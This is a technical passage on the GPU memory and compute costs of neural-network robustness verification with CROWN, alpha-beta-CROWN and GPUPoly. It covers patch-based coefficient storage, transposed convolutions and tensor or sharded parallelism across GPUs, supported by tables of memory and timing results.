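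The main weakness is that per-neuron relaxations treat the ball as a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the backward pass and its slopes but replaces the constant added at each ReLU layer with one that holds for a ball. This adds one parameter per layer, and on the largest network SDP-CROWN took about 1.5 times as long as alpha-CROWN.

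## When the coefficient matrices do not fit in GPU memory

On image networks, full backward propagation often needs more memory than a GPU has, even when its running time would be acceptable. Several methods reduce memory use without changing the bound. Splitting the work across two GPUs can also help, but one way of splitting it loosens the bound.

### Three matrices for one layer

Take a convolutional layer with 64 channels at 32 by 32 positions, which has 65,536 neurons, and suppose the layer before it has the same size. The input is a colour image of 3,072 numbers, and there are ten classes. Each entry takes four bytes as a 32-bit number, so for one image and one side of the bounds the matrices take:

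| Matrix | Rows × columns | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, from this layer to the one before | 65,536 × 65,536 | 16 GiB |
| Forward, from the inputs to this layer | 65,536 × 3,072 | 768 MiB |
| Backward, from the outputs to this layer | 10 × 65,536 | 2.5 MiB |

(A GiB is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a GB.)

Actual memory use is higher because the upper and lower bounds usually have separate matrices, and the GPU holds both the old matrix and the new one while it multiplies by the next layer's weights. A backward pass across three such layers therefore needs four 16 GiB matrices in memory at once. IBP stores only two numbers per neuron, which takes 512 KiB for the layer.

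Depth hardly affects peak memory use, because the program can discard a pass's matrices once that pass has produced the bounds l and u for a layer. The two widest layers therefore determine the peak.

### 12 GB for a four-layer network

Lyu and colleagues found in 2021 that CROWN used more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network they call small. A layer with 32 channels at 32 by 32 positions has 32,768 neurons, so a coefficient matrix between two such layers takes 4 GiB. Storing an old and a new matrix for each of the lower and upper bounds takes 16 GiB.

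The coefficient matrices take up so much memory partly because of how they are stored. In *bound layers*, a file from their published code, the backward pass stores a lower-bound and an upper-bound coefficient for every combination of image, target neuron and neuron in the current layer. In a convolutional network most of these coefficients are zero, because each neuron depends on only a small part of the layer before it. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) report in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that the PyTorch implementations of CROWN available at the time had the same problem and ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

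Newer software needs much less memory. The *auto_LiRPA* library added a memory-efficient GPU implementation of backward bounds for convolutional layers on 31 October 2020, according to its repository's news list. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured the memory use of alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on that library, on two CIFAR-100 residual networks from the 2024 verification competition. The medium-sized network needed 0.96 GB on one GPU during branch and bound. For the large one, alpha-CROWN proved the property before any splitting, and the run needed 4.6 GB. More than 4 GB of that went to the optimized slopes of the lower lines, which leaves little for the coefficient matrices. The comparison with Lyu and colleagues' results is rough because the networks differ.

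### A few rows at a time

The simplest remedy is to compute the matrix in pieces. Each row belongs to one target neuron and can be computed independently, so the program can run the backward pass for 1,024 neurons, keep their l and u, discard the matrix and repeat for the next 1,024. For the layer above, each piece takes 256 MiB instead of 16 GiB, and the program makes 64 passes. The bounds and the number of multiplications stay the same. The computation takes longer only if the pieces are too small to use the GPU fully.

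In the extreme case, a piece is a single row of 256 KiB, so plain CROWN can run on almost any GPU that can hold the network. Splitting works less well when the program has to differentiate the bounds, because it then needs the intermediate results of every piece and must either keep them all in memory or compute them again.

### Storing only the patches

Convolutions allow a larger saving. With a 3 by 3 filter, a neuron reads a square of 3 by 3 positions in the layer before, in all 64 channels. Its row therefore has 9·64 = 576 nonzero coefficients out of 65,536. Müller and colleagues call the set of neurons that a target depends on its dependence set, and their verifier GPUPoly stores only the coefficients in it. If the square is W positions wide at one layer, then one layer further back its width is

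(W − 1)·s + f

where f is the width of the filter and s is its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. With 3 by 3 filters and stride 1, the widths are 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. For our layer, the matrix takes 16·W² MiB:

| Convolutions crossed | Width of the patch | Memory, one side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 144 MiB |
| 2 | 5 | 400 MiB |
| 3 | 7 | 784 MiB |
| 5 | 11 | 1.9 GiB |
| 15 | 31 | 15 GiB |

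The saving shrinks as the pass moves back, and after 15 convolutions the patch covers almost the whole image. With stride 2, the patch widths are 3, 7, 15 and 31, so it reaches that size after only four convolutions. There is no saving for fully connected layers, because each neuron depends on the entire previous layer.

The coefficients stay local but vary by position. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, but the ReLU step multiplies each coefficient by the slope of a particular neuron. After the first ReLU, each target neuron has its own patch of coefficients, so the program has to store one patch per row instead of a single filter.

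In a residual network, GPUPoly propagates the patches backward through each branch separately. The resulting patches may differ in size, so it aligns them before adding their coefficients.

### Transposed convolutions

A transposed convolution moves a coefficient matrix back across a convolution using the filter directly. For our layer, the filter has 64·64·9 = 36,864 weights and takes 144 KiB, while the same convolution written out as an ordinary weight matrix would take 16 GiB. The transposed convolution multiplies each output neuron's coefficient by the filter's weights and adds the results to the coefficients of the input neurons connected to that output neuron.

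For the output pass, as in CROWN-IBP, it is enough to have the GPU process the ten rows of the output matrix, with 65,536 entries each, as ten images with 64 channels. Certified training must still store this small matrix for every image in the batch and at every layer, which is why the larger networks of Xu and colleagues ran out of memory without loss fusion.

GPUPoly applies the same idea to hidden layers, with one small transposed convolution for each row that maps its patch to the next, larger patch. The two techniques together reduce the number of operations as well as the memory. Consider a network with six convolutional layers of 65,536 neurons each, 3 by 3 filters and stride 1. Ignoring the edges of the image, one side of the hidden-layer bounds takes:

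| Method | Largest matrix | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions written out as matrices | 16 GiB | 2.9×10^15 |
| Transposed convolutions on full rows | 16 GiB | 2.5×10^13 |
| The same, 1,024 rows at a time | 256 MiB | 2.5×10^13 |
| Transposed convolutions on patches | 1.9 GiB | 7.3×10^11 |
| The same, 1,024 rows at a time | 30 MiB | 7.3×10^11 |

A GPU that performs 10^13 multiplications a second would need almost five minutes for the top row and less than a tenth of a second for the bottom row. All five rows give the same bound. The patches also change the comparison with forward mode, which takes 5.8×10^11 multiplications on this network if it stores a coefficient for every input. Using the same locality in forward mode reduces the count to 3.2×10^10, because a neuron in an early layer depends on only a few pixels.

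### GPUPoly's timings

GPUPoly computes the DeepPoly bound, so its results are as tight as full CROWN's. When a coefficient matrix does not fit in memory, GPUPoly splits it into groups of rows. Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on a 16 GB GPU and compared it with CROWN-IBP, the tightest existing method that could handle their larger networks. The table gives the number of images each method verified and its median time per image.

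| Network | Neurons | Images tried | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 88,000 | 9,901 | 0 (0.3 ms) | 8,885 (266 ms) |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP training | 176,000 | 9,895 | 4,071 (0.2 ms) | 7,122 (9 ms) |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI training | 230,000 | 4,615 | 1,672 (0.9 ms) | 2,838 (4.5 ms) |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP training | 230,000 | 4,540 | 3,289 (0.3 ms) | 3,298 (3.8 ms) |

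DiffAI is another form of certified training. On the normally trained network, bounding the hidden layers with intervals verified none of the images, while full backward propagation verified 90%. On the last network, which had been trained for narrow intervals at the same ε, the number of images verified by the two methods differed by only nine.

Network size does not predict running time. The normally trained network is the smallest of the four, but it took about 60 times as long as the CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI. This is probably because GPUPoly drops the rows of stable neurons, and certified training such as DiffAI leaves far fewer unstable ones. GPUPoly's largest test, a 34-layer residual network with nearly a million neurons, took about 34.5 milliseconds per image, but that network was also trained with DiffAI. A normally trained network of that size would probably take much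 longer.

GPUPoly also protects its bounds against rounding errors by storing each coefficient as an interval. This more than doubles the number of operations and doubles the memory, so the 1.9 GiB in the patch table would become 3.8 GiB. CROWN-IBP's PyTorch implementation does not have this protection.

### The settings in alpha-beta-CROWN

Users of alpha-beta-CROWN control these techniques through a few settings. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of a MATLAB interface to the verifier released in 2026, describes them as follows:

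| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| convolution mode | patches | patches are efficient but may not support every architecture; "matrix" is slower and supports more |
| CROWN batch size | 10^9 | size of the batches in a CROWN pass |
| label batch size | 32 | number of target classes that alpha-CROWN handles at once |
| sparse intermediate bounds | on | uses a sparse form for the hidden-layer bounds |
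| shared slopes | off | saves memory but loosens the bound |

The documentation prints the CROWN batch size as 109, presumably 10^9 with its superscript lost. A limit of a billion rows has no effect on networks of this size, so a user who runs out of memory has to lower it. The label batch setting limits the output rows in the same way. On CIFAR-100, which has 99 margins to prove, alpha-CROWN needs four batches. Neither batch setting changes the number of multiplications, but switching from patches to full matrices takes 35 times as many in the six-layer example, even with transposed convolutions.

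auto_LiRPA has an "economic" setting for Transformers that computes interval bounds on the product of two perturbed matrices without writing out every elementary multiplication. With four heads, 32 words and 64 numbers per word in each head, the attention scores alone require 262,144 such multiplications.

### Splitting the weights and the matrices across two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to auto_LiRPA and tested each on two 48 GB GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices. In a network with one hidden layer, each GPU holds the rows of W_1 and the columns of W_2 for half of the hidden neurons. It computes its half of the product, and the GPUs then add their results.

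The test network has 4,096 input dimensions, 262,144 hidden neurons and one output, and the experiment computed bounds for a batch of 2,048 examples. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two, close to the ideal factor of 2. This network has no matrix between two hidden layers. The weights take 4 GiB, and each array with one number per hidden neuron and example takes another 2 GiB, so the large batch accounts for most of the memory.

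Deeper networks have hidden neurons inside the divided part, and these need l and u. A backward pass for each of them would have to exchange data between the GPUs at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin bound these neurons with IBP. They measured the largest change in any output bound on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, at ε = 0.02:

| Network | Divided zones | Change in lower bound | Change in upper bound |
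|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, competition benchmark | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers, PyTorch model | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 4 layers, competition benchmark | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 layers, competition benchmark | 3 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds stay valid, but a lower bound that has dropped by 792 is very unlikely to prove that a margin is positive. With one zone, the difference is only rounding error. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say this is because the zone contains no ReLU. A zone at the start of the network would be harmless even if it contained a ReLU, because IBP over a box is exact for the first layer. In the example network, dividing the second layer in this way would raise the upper bound on z3 from 2 to 3 and the bound on y from 3.5 to 3.75, the CROWN-IBP result.

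### Splitting only the weights

Fully sharded data parallelism divides the stored weights between two GPUs without changing the calculation. Just before computing a layer, each GPU collects the missing part of the weight matrix from the other, and it deletes the full matrix as soon as the layer is done. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and the bounds were identical to the last bit in all eight test cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin implemented this in about 100 lines of code, compared with about 500 for tensor parallelism.

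They measured memory on fully connected networks with 784 inputs. The baseline is the memory in use before the bound computation starts.

| Width, layers | Baseline, one GPU | Baseline, each of two | Peak, one GPU | Peak, each of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, 4 layers | 2.3 GB | 0.4 GB | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 8,192, 4 layers | 8.8 GB | 1.6 GB | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 4,096, 8 layers | 9.7 GB | 0.9 GB | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |

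Baseline memory fell by 82 to 90% and peak memory by 34 to 39%. At widths of 1,024 and below, exchanging weights cancelled any saving in peak memory.

Dividing the weights cannot explain most of the 6.5 GB drop in peak memory. A weight matrix of width 4,096 takes 64 MiB, so the eight-layer network has at most 512 MiB of weights, and halving them frees at most 256 MiB per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula predicts a peak saving of only 12 to 21% for four layers. They attribute the rest to fragmented memory and to buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates while it builds its graph. The sharded version partly avoids both. A single-GPU program that avoided the same buffers might save nearly as much.

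They report memory use but no running times. Collecting the weights must take some time, and full backward propagation uses the early layers' weights again in every later layer's pass. The data to transfer grows with the square of the width and the matrix products with its cube, so the transfer delay should matter less on wide networks. Tensor parallelism, by contrast, also divides the multiplications between the GPUs.

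In branch and bound, sharding the weights saved almost no memory. On the six-layer MNIST network, the weights take 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB per GPU on two. On the medium-sized CIFAR-100 network, the peak fell slightly, from 960 MB to 930 MB per GPU. On the large one, which needed no splitting, it rose from 4,611 MB to 4,642 MB. An early comparison had shown a 27-fold advantage for sharding, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin then noticed that the two versions were processing different numbers of subproblems.

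### What more memory can and cannot fix

Plain CROWN's memory use depends mostly on how many rows it computes at once, so its main limit is the number of operations. CROWN took half an hour per image on a CPU for Lyu and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take about 200 days.

DeepPoly's CPU version stores only the nonzero coefficients and ran on a machine with 512 GB of memory, yet it took a median of 309 seconds per image on the 230,000-neuron network trained with DiffAI. GPUPoly took 4.5 milliseconds with 16 GB. It was faster because it did fewer operations and ran more of them in parallel.

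Extra GPUs help less than their combined memory suggests. In a fully connected network, the coefficient matrix grows with the square of the width, so two GPUs that split it evenly can handle layers about 1.4 times as wide. The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the width, to about 2.8 times as many, so each GPU does about 1.4 times as much work as one GPU did at the original width. A deeper network also needs more multiplications, but its matrices are no larger, so extra memory doesn't reduce that work.

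Memory still directly limits the optimized slopes, because the verifier needs them throughout the optimization. During branch and bound, memory also determines how many subproblems fit into one batch. On the six-layer MNIST network, batches of 512 subproblems needed 212 MB and batches of 4,096 needed 1,537 MB, or about 0.4 MB per subproblem. Smaller batches use less of the GPU's parallelism. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore name dividing the slopes across GPUs as the next step. They also suggest giving each GPU its own share of the subproblems, which would shorten the search as well as save memory.
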